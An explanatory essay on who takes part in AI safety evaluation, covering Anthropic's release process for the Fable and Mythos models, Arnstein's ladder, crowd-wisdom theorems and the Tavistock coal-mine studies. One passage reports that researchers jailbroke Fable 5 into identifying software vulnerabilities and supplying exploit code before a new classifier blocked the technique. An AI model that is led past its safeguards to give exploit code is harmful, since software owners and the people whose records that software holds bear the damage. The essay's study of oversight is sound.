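# Participation and Diversity in AI Safety Evaluation and Decision-Making

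## What AI safety evaluation is and where people take part in it

AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause harm, and how severe that harm could be. The harm may be an insult, false medical advice, usable instructions for making a pathogen, or files that an AI agent deletes without permission. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do most of this testing. Contractors, outside research groups, government institutes and members of the public also do some.

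A test result does not settle whether a system is safe enough to release, because someone still has to decide which harms count, how much of a harm is too much, and what happens when a model exceeds the limit. Participation means taking part in an evaluation or decision in any role, from supplying ratings to holding a vote or veto, so two people who both favour "more participation" may want quite different things.

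### One model from design to release

Claude Fable, from the US frontier developer Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and has replaced it twice since, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November. Each Fable model has a counterpart called Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

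Safety evaluation begins with choosing which harms to consider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect a month after Fable 5's launch, covers only catastrophic risks. It lists four capabilities that call for stronger protection: helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams to design new ones, sabotage by the AI system itself, and the automation of research. The company addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes many competing lists of harms from universities, governments and industry.

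People often choose which harms to evaluate by how easy they are to measure, so whoever picks the measure also picks, to some extent, the harm. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave an example at a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Givens recalled that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

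The next step is to write the safety policy, the rules that define which of a system's outputs or actions count as failures. These rules have to be more specific than a category of harm such as "chemical weapons". For example, they have to specify whether the model may explain how a nerve agent affects the body while refusing to explain how to make one. Company staff usually write the rules, sometimes with advice from specialists. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that even when frontline workers and community members join an evaluation, they rarely have the power to shape what it measures.

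Red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find and fix its flaws, involves more people. An Anthropic manager told reporters that Fable 5 had gone through internal safety evaluations, internal red teaming and outside adversarial testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Outside testers are typically hired specialists.

Raters judge whether a system's output is safe or breaks the safety policy. Developers commonly find raters through contractors or online work platforms, and use their answers to count failures and to train automated classifiers, which then label far more outputs than people could read. At the National Academies workshop, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that raters found this way sometimes give answers far from the experience of most of a system's users. Researchers have run experiments to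 test whether raters of different races and ethnicities judge the same output differently.

Someone must then set thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for instance, is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Company staff must use a good deal of judgement to decide whether either condition is met. The company can also change what it must do when a threshold is met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that structure with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The chief executive and a staff member called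 the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Under the Anthropic policy, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it, but two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. Outside review of the report is required only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

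Outside evaluators may still test the model itself. In its assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that findings from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated research was low. Governments can test models too, mostly by invitation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the US government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers choose whether to take part, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety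 testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

The last stage is handling incidents, which Fable 5 reached within days. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code for exploiting one. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic built a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the Center for AI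 Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined it. The government lifted its order on June 30. Anthropic also opened a programme through which security researchers can report further jailbreaks.

Outside the frontier companies, people take part at other points. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects, mostly public, civic and humanitarian. People helped formulate the problem in 85 of them, and took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in 9. These figures cannot show how common participation is, because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions.

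### Arnstein's ladder

The standard tool for comparing such roles comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many residents' committees that had no decisions to make. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. The lowest two of its eight rungs are "non-participation", the next three are "tokenism", and the top three are degrees of citizen power.

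Arnstein wrote about housing and anti-poverty programmes, so any placement of AI practices on the ladder is an interpretation. A reasonable one looks like this:

| Rung | What happens on it | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Citizens sit on rubber-stamp committees that exist to win their support | An advisory council that a company shows to the press and never asks for advice |
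| 2. Therapy | Officials treat a grievance as a fault in the person who has it | Training that teaches users to trust a system they have complained about |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, from officials to citizens | A published risk report |
| 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | A user survey; a rater's scores |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide | A community panel whose advice on the safety policy the company may reject |
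| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | A joint board that must agree before the safety policy changes |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto | A community that controls the licence to its language data and can refuse a use |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A community that builds and governs its own system |

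AI counterparts to the ladder's lower rungs are easy to find. For the upper rungs, *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, cites a five-level version of the ladder adapted to data and AI. In that version, citizen-led governance boards are an example of the "empowering" level.

Raters belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, if they are on the ladder at all. Her own example of consultation was the attitude survey, and her criticism of it also applies to rating. Surveys repeatedly found that poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. A rater who must say whether an answer breaks a rule is similarly limited, because the form has no place to say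 that the rule is wrong. Being paid does not move anyone up the ladder either, since, as Arnstein pointed out, a programme could employ poor residents at any of the eight rungs, whether to use their insight or to keep them quiet.

*The Right to AI* (2025) places users' participation in AI practice at informing or consultation at best, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle levels of participation. Mushkani's collection has 39 community-led projects and only 6 public consultations, but it excludes projects that stopped at user testing. It is therefore weak evidence of ordinary practice, and its counts can be accurate without contradicting the two papers.

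Arnstein knew that the ladder simplified. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, she wrote, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder is also hard to apply to AI because a single scale from less power to more suggests that people gain every kind of influence over a decision together, when they often gain one kind without another.

### Supplying information, deciding and stopping

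It helps to ask separately who supplies information, who decides, and who can stop a decision. In the case of Fable 5, three different parties filled these roles. Amazon's researchers supplied the information about the jailbreak, Anthropic had decided to release the model, and the US government stopped it.

Arnstein's cities show that the power to pass a plan and the power to block it can belong to different groups. In Philadelphia a residents' organisation held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, so the other members could outvote it. But the residents could still block a plan, because none could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated away their differences. In New Haven a residents' corporation held a majority, eleven of twenty-one seats, and had the power to draft the entire plan, but the city council kept a final veto.

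The distinction matters for AI because someone who can veto a release cannot use that veto to add a neglected harm to the list of tests or rewrite a rule that raters are applying. People who shape the tests, in turn, may have no say over the release. Saying that a group "has a role in AI safety" therefore means little without specifying which of these things the group can do.

A government's formal powers can also be a misleading guide to its actual influence. The June executive order gave the US government no veto. According to the text quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the government still stopped Fable 5, using export controls. It did not need an order to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which, Sobhan reported, OpenAI limited to vetted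 partners at the government's request.

The wider public had none of the three powers in these episodes, and too little information to reach even the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

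### Kinds of diversity

Calls for diversity among the people in these roles may concern demography (race, ethnicity, gender, age, country), expertise or opinion. A group can be very diverse in one of these respects and hardly at all in another.

The meeting behind the report by François and colleagues brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists from universities, companies, civil society and government, but the participants concluded that the communities most affected by AI harms had too few ways to take part. Under the Anthropic policy, outside reviewers should have experience with dangerous capabilities, reason to be candid and no financial interest in the company, but the selection criteria do not mention demography.

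Demographic variety does not guarantee variety of opinion. Arnstein cites a 1968 federal staff study of Model Cities, which found that the residents taking part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class. They lived in the neighbourhoods the programme served, but their agreement to a plan was a poor guide to the views of their unemployed, young or more militant neighbours.

Which kind of diversity matters depends on the task. Judging whether a synthesis route for a toxin would work requires chemists, but their age doesn't matter. A panel judging whether a joke demeans Nigerians plausibly needs some Nigerian members. How far a chatbot should be allowed to persuade people politically is a dispute about values, so a panel whose members already agreed on the answer would be of little use, even if they looked different from one another.

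Researchers normally rely on participants to report their own race and ethnicity by choosing from a list, sometimes with the option of picking several entries or writing in their own. The lists tend to follow national censuses, which differ between countries. Federal standards in the United States long counted a person of Egyptian descent as White, until a 2024 revision created a Middle Eastern or North African category. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered "Arab" under "Other ethnic group". Brazil's census asks about "colour or race" and includes *parda*, roughly "brown" or mixed, which has no exact American equivalent, while the French census does not ask about race. The same person can therefore belong to a minority category in one study and the majority category in another.

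## Arguments for and against widening participation

Advocates of wider participation in AI safety give several reasons for it, which can hold or fail separately. François and colleagues list four. First, outsiders may notice failures that developers miss. Second, they may offset the bias of a company that judges its own product. Third, under democratic principles, people affected by AI should have a voice in its development and oversight, and their involvement makes decisions more legitimate. Fourth, wide input strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, which keeps knowledge and influence from being concentrated in a few large companies. This last reason is more an argument against concentrated control than for any particular kind of participant.

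The argument about bias needs the fewest premises. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a motive to find it safe, and someone without that motive may be harder to satisfy. But this is an argument for independence, and the case for diversity among participants needs a further one. An independent examiner need not differ from the company's staff in race, gender, age or country, and a diverse panel would not help much if the company could end its contracts at will.

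### Crowds and correct answers

One such argument is mathematical. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses a result called the diversity prediction theorem, which applies when several people guess a number and the group takes the mean of their guesses:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's mean guess and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each guess and the truth. Diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the group's mean guess.

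Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers from a chatbot contain dangerous medical advice, and that three people guess 40, 48 and 65. Their squared errors are 100, 4 and 225, which average 109.67. The mean guess is 51, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The guesses are 11, 3 and 14 away from the mean, and the squares of these distances average 108.67. Subtracting 108.67 from 109.67 gives the crowd's squared error of 1.

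The equation is true by algebra for any set of guesses, so it doesn't show whom to recruit. If the third person guesses 80 instead of 65, diversity rises from 108.67 to 298.67, but the crowd's error also rises, from 1 to 36, because the average individual error rises by even more. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) makes the general point that more diversity can often increase the average distance from the truth.

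"Diversity" here means only the spread of the guesses. It is zero if three women from three continents all guess 40, and 108.67 if three brothers guess 40, 48 and 65.

Another formula in Page's slides is more helpful, because it separates what averaging removes from what it leaves behind:

expected crowd error = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

B is the average bias of the n people, Var is the average variance of their guesses, and Cov is the average covariance, which measures how much their errors vary together. As the group grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the bias and covariance terms remain. If a thousand raters have wrongly learned from the same guidelines that a certain kind of answer is harmless, adding a thousand more with the same training will not correct the error. People with a different background might correct it, if they do not make the same mistake.

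The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a comparable result for votes in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains that the theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely than not to be right. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 3 voters is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Enlarging a group therefore makes its decisions worse when the question tends to mislead its members.

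Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters violate the independence assumption, which they blame for the conclusion that very large crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Raters violate the independence assumption whenever the same false answer sounds convincing to all of them.

In 2004 Page and Lu Hong went further and published the most famous argument of this kind, a theorem they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that a case for a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, cited the theorem, as did a brief to the US Supreme Court that defended diversity in the armed forces.

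A "problem solver" in Hong and Page's model is a rule for moving from one candidate solution to another. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four candidates, of which d is the best:

| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
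| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the most able, reaching an average value of 0.75 across the four starting points, while the other two each average 0.69. But Solver 1 gets stuck at b, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solvers 1 and 2 together always succeed. From a, for example, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves on to c, and Solver 1 finishes at d. Solver 3 also differs from Solver 1, but those two together still get stuck at b. Romaniega concludes that the theorem requires someone who is more able at the points where the others fall short, which is different from diversity.

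Hong and Page's theorem assumes that all solvers value the solutions alike, that exactly one solution is best, that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and that some solver can always improve on any solution except the best. From these assumptions it follows almost immediately that the whole pool of solvers, working in turn, will find the best solution. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions.

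Thompson also showed how heavily the proof relies on clones, or copies of the same solver. If each face of a die represents a different solver, 50 throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Picking the best 50 from 10,000 throws will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver. The first group does better because it has the best solver and five others, but a real employer can't hire the same applicant 50 times.

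Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, then assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the random groups won because they were diverse. Thompson attributes their success to randomness, which often improves algorithms.

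*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, argues that her criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. It does find considerable value in what she says about randomisation. The complaint about mathematics seems partly fair, since a simple model can still explain why a team of near-identical experts gets stuck together. But a company cannot use the model to work out whether an outsider it is thinking of inviting resembles Solver 2 or Solver 3.

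The model also does not include race or gender. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that it concerns perspectives, meaning how someone represents the possible solutions, and heuristics, meaning how someone searches through them. Drawing conclusions about demographic diversity from the model requires the further premise that people from different groups think differently about the task at hand. Page's slides cite research on such differences, in which Westerners and East Asians described the same scene differently. Whether raters of different ethnicities judge safety differently also needs to be measured.

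A more basic limit is that all these theorems need a correct answer, and only some safety questions have one, such as whether a jailbreak works. Even for those questions, adding people or diversity may not be what is needed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. The question of how far a chatbot should be allowed to persuade people politically has no agreed truth against which to measure the crowd's error, and people value the candidate answers differently, which violates Hong and Page's first assumption.

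### What experience adds

Standpoint theory links social position to knowledge more directly. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, arguing that what people notice depends partly on where they stand in society, and that people low in a hierarchy can have an advantage in understanding it. A live-in servant, for example, has to learn the family's habits and expectations, whereas the family can get by without knowing much about the servant. In most versions of the theory, belonging to a disadvantaged group is not enough to give a rater this advantage, because people gain a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them.

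In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that "lived-experience experts" should help design evaluations, collect the data and interpret the results. Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights abuses.

HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the five areas where Matias and Price think the public can help: equipoise, measurement, explanation of a system's outputs, inference from its data, and interpretation of the findings. By "equipoise" they mean that people who disagree commit themselves to a shared process and accept its outcome. As an example of the measurement problem, a hospital that measures health by spending will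 record an improvement when patients stop coming to the doctor, and patients are well placed to explain why that is wrong.

In Price's favourite example, the Chicago police department had published its own summaries of complaints against officers, and in 2020 a judge forced it to release the complaints themselves. According to HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, the Invisible Institute, a Chicago nonprofit, organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise some of them, and a model trained on the volunteers' categories sorted the rest. Some complaints that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape had appeared in the official summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search.

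This result is striking, but the volunteers' experience may not explain it. The police were summarising complaints against their own colleagues, and any independent reader might have recognised a rape. The project had no comparison group, such as hired lawyers from another city, to test this. A second finding fits the argument better, because the volunteers raised a question rather than correcting the police's summaries. They noticed how often people complained that the police had failed to respond to missing-person reports, which led two researchers to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

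A cross-section of the population may be the wrong group to ask if experience is what matters. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, a guide for health researchers, says that patients and carers cannot stand in for "the public", whose role is to consider the common good. It advises researchers to involve the people with the most relevant experience, who are sometimes health professionals. By that reasoning, a few former patients and crisis-line staff could be more useful for testing a mental-health chatbot than a representative sample of a thousand adults.

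### Who counts as affected

Some arguments for widening participation are based on what participants know. On these arguments alone, experts could still make the decisions themselves once they had learned what the participants know. According to the argument from legitimacy, consulting participants for their knowledge is not enough, because people are owed a say even if they have nothing new to contribute. This argument is usually based on the all-affected principle, which is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it.

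The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because someone must first determine who those people are. An electorate cannot vote on its own membership before it exists, a difficulty that political theorists call the boundary problem. Who is affected also depends on what gets decided, which depends on who decides. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a consistent reading of the principle would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

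The boundary problem is acute for AI companies. Releasing a model that can find software vulnerabilities affects its users, the owners of the software, and the people whose records the software holds, many of whom have never used a chatbot. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, most of the people affected could not vote in the United States.

François and colleagues compare AI safety with car safety. A car safety standard may protect only the driver, or it may also protect small children and disabled passengers, or even pedestrians. A larger car may please its buyer but make the road more dangerous for everyone else, and people can reasonably disagree about whether exhaust fumes are a car safety issue. François and colleagues complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate on users, who are the equivalent of drivers, and neglect the people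 about whom a system makes decisions.

Theorists have proposed ways to limit the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Some would give people influence in proportion to their stake, which requires someone to measure the stakes. Others would give a vote only to those who must obey the decision, which excludes people who are affected but not bound by it, such as the pedestrian. The principle seems more useful for identifying obvious omissions than for determining everyone who should have a vote. For example, disabled applicants clearly belonged in the discussion of New York's hiring audits, even without a complete list of affected parties.

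### Expertise, secrecy and delay

Most people cannot tell whether a synthesis route for a toxin would work, and polling more of them may not help. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. One reply is to ask people only what they can answer. *Experimental Publics* connects today's public red-teaming events with a 1920s dispute between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could master public questions. Dewey replied that citizens still know best how a problem affects them, just as the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

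Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches works well for insults, bad medical advice and unfair refusals. It works less well for catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic that someone causes with the help of a chatbot, because nobody has experienced one yet. A specialist's knowledge of pathogens is probably the best substitute for that experience, but it gives the specialist no special authority over how large a chance of such a pandemic is acceptable in return for faster medical research.

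Wider participation could also spread dangerous information. *Democratising AI* gives the example of a tool that people could easily repurpose to discover new toxins for chemical weapons, and concludes that access for everyone may not always be desirable. The same caution applies to the results of dangerous-capability tests. But people can have a say over a tool's rules without having access to the tool. A panel could decide how much help a model may give a chemist without reading instructions for making a toxin. It would have to trust someone's summary of the danger, which gives whoever writes the summary considerable power. Vetting a few members to see the full evidence would reduce that problem without removing it. Officials can also withhold far more than dangerous technical details. The White House, for example, did not even publish its framework for voluntary testing.

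Public participation also takes time. The government's order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which was too short to recruit, brief and hear from a representative panel. This is an argument against public participation during emergencies, but a panel could still decide in advance what should count as an emergency and who may act in one.

Cost is a harder objection to dismiss. Participants bear any costs that the organisers don't cover, and François and colleagues warn that participation can become an exploitative form of free labour. Paying participants is not a simple solution, as they cite research on blood donors suggesting that many people act mainly from moral motives and that money can reduce participation.

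### Himmelreich's five objections

Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. His first objection is that the call is weakly grounded because it does not answer any demand for legitimation. This objection has some force, since states owe their citizens a justification because they coerce them, while a company that sells a writing assistant coerces nobody. But public agencies use AI too. HRDAG worked with the American Civil Liberties Union on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that wrongly marked certain families as "high risk" in the welfare system, and those families could not switch to another provider.

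He also thinks that democratising AI is redundant because it overlaps with existing governance structures. How redundant it is depends on those structures. A country whose regulator can refuse to license a dangerous model may have little need for a separate citizens' panel. A panel would duplicate less under the American scheme, which is voluntary.

The third objection is that participation consumes resources, which leads to injustices. People with two jobs and small children have few free evenings, so open meetings tend to favour those who are already comfortable. Selecting participants by lot and giving them paid leave would help, but it would cost money. The fourth objection is that participation is "morally myopic" and creates its own oversights. A majority may well forget minorities, foreigners and people not yet born, but so may a group of engineers. The usual protection in both cases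 is a set of rights that neither group can override.

His last objection is the strongest. He argues that participation is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that inspire it. The advocates who asked why New York's hiring audits left out disability got an explanation but no audit. A legal duty to test for disability discrimination would have helped them, but more chances to ask might not have. Their case shows how an omission can come to light, but also that little changes when the people who point it out have no power.

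Himmelreich still wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government, and says that the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight plausible-looking arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks. The two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since both would get much of what they want from a regulator that had to publish its tests and answer objections.

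### Can one member speak for a group?

A panel that reserves places for Black or Nigerian members may be accused of treating people of the same race or nationality as interchangeable. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) regards this as the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group. The claim that men cannot represent women seems to imply that women cannot represent men, and that any woman can represent all women, whatever their politics, race or ethnicity.

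Jane Mansbridge's "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent 'Yes'" argues that the benefits of descriptive representation, in which representatives share the characteristics or experience of the people they represent, outweigh its disadvantages in four situations. The first is distrust between groups, where shared experience makes communication easier. The second is what Mansbridge calls uncrystallised interests, where an issue is so new that nobody has a settled position on it and representatives have to draw on experience instead of a manifesto. Many questions about AI are of this kind. The third is a history in which others thought the group unfit to rule, and the fourth is a government that has little legitimacy in the group's eyes because of past discrimination.

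Critics had asked whether left-handers and redheads should have representatives as well. Mansbridge says they should when it matters, so left-handers should be heard on the design of surgical instruments. By the same reasoning, people with a regional accent have a claim to help test a voice assistant. She suggests a stricter test for special measures such as reserved seats, based on whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would give it, whether its members think themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately made that difficult or illegal. Because this justification for reserved seats is historical, it lapses once the barriers are gone.

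In theory, one member of a group is enough to bring its perspective into a discussion, but Mansbridge argues that several are better in practice. They develop ideas together, give one another the confidence to dissent, and can spread across the committees that do the substantive work. Most importantly, they disagree with one another. Mansbridge mentions William Gray and George Crockett, two Black members of Congress. Gray did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. A Congress with both men represented African Americans better than it would have with either alone. A panel with a single Black member cannot show this kind of disagreement, and its other members may mistake that person's opinion for the view of Black people in general.

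Mansbridge thinks that reserving seats for a group sacrifices little talent if the reasons for the group's absence have nothing to do with ability. Choosing a whole legislature by lot would sacrifice more. Voters may also become complacent, assuming that a representative who resembles them is looking after them. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire's legislature had more women than any other state's, but most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women.

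Elected representatives do not always need to resemble the people they represent. A right-handed politician who will lose office by ignoring left-handers has reason enough to vote for their interests. Members of AI companies' panels are not elected, so it is more valuable for them to share the experiences of the groups they represent. The lack of elections also means that a group cannot remove a panel member who neglects its interests.

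In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge still finds the four situations relevant in most cases, and is more favourable to some kinds of quota, at least outside the United States. She makes an exception where a treaty guarantees an Indigenous people its own representatives, since she thinks the treaty should prevail whatever the other circumstances. She also accepts evidence from the political scientist Katherine Tate that having a Black representative makes Black constituents feel better represented but does not raise their trust in the political system as a whole, which complicates the argument from legitimacy.

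## The sociotechnical systems approach to sharing power

Even a well-chosen panel achieves little if its advice goes to a manager who is free to ignore it. Sociotechnical researchers therefore look at the whole arrangement in which people make a decision. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. The idea comes from studies of British coal mines, which found that teams using the same machinery could get very different results depending on how they divided the work and who gave the orders.

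### Self-governing miners

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, began to study the coal industry. The government had recently nationalised the mines, and productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Trist (1981), who helped start this research, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that men were leaving for factory jobs and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

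Before mechanisation, small groups of miners handled the whole job of getting coal and supervised themselves. Machines allowed managers to open a much longer coal face, the "longwall", and to spread the work over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, often by coercion.

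Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the consequences in a 1951 paper that became the founding text of the field. Men on one shift depended on others they rarely saw. They protected themselves by forming cliques, blaming the other shifts and staying away from work.

Bamforth had also seen an alternative on a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Groups in a new seam, the Haighmoor, swapped tasks and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. A manager had devised the technical layout, but the miners had proposed how to staff it, drawing on customs from before mechanisation. Output was high and accidents were infrequent. The coal board's local division nevertheless refused to let the research continue, and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor groups in the 1951 paper. According to Trist, the division's members feared the shift in power that would follow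 if groups became more autonomous.

Later in the 1950s, the Tavistock researchers compared the two ways of working in Durham. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. One had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. The other had a single team of 41 men who shared their pay equally and organised their own rotation of tasks and shifts.

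| | 14 separate groups | One self-governing team |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Weeks worked without losing a round of cutting | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Most of the extra work on the first face came from one group making work for another. The cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton, and often left coal that the pullers had to clear before they could move the conveyor. Nobody objected, because the extra work carried extra pay. Although every group did its own job, the resulting extra work took up about a quarter of the working time.

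The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-government, because the single team also had a shared wage, 42% of which depended on output. The other face also had a less efficient system for hauling coal away, and the output figures above are not adjusted for this. Trist reports that in another comparison, between faces with similar equipment, conditions and men, the self-governing groups produced 25% more.

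The researchers concluded that an organisation should design its technology and its way of working at the same time, instead of choosing the machines first and fitting people around them. They called this joint optimisation. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* summarises the principles that Albert Cherns, a Tavistock associate, drew from it in 1976. Cherns held that managers should specify only what is essential and let the group decide the rest, and that information about a group's performance should go to the group before it goes to management. He also held that a democratic workplace requires a democratic design process. By these standards most AI rating work is badly designed, because raters apply a safety policy they had no part in writing.

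The miners' authority was limited. They decided how to get the coal, but not who owned the mine, how fast to mechanise it, or whether their own arrangement would continue. When the researchers reported the Durham results in 1958, the National Coal Board did not dispute them, but it was closing pits and negotiating with the union, and would not encourage anything that might upset the balance. In Ahmedabad, India, weavers at a textile mill designed their own group system. The results surpassed expectations, but other mills did not copy it. The leader of the local textile union told Trist that the other owners did not want to share the power. These cases suggest that AI companies may not adopt wider participation even if experiments show that it finds more failures.

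### STPA, from losses to causes

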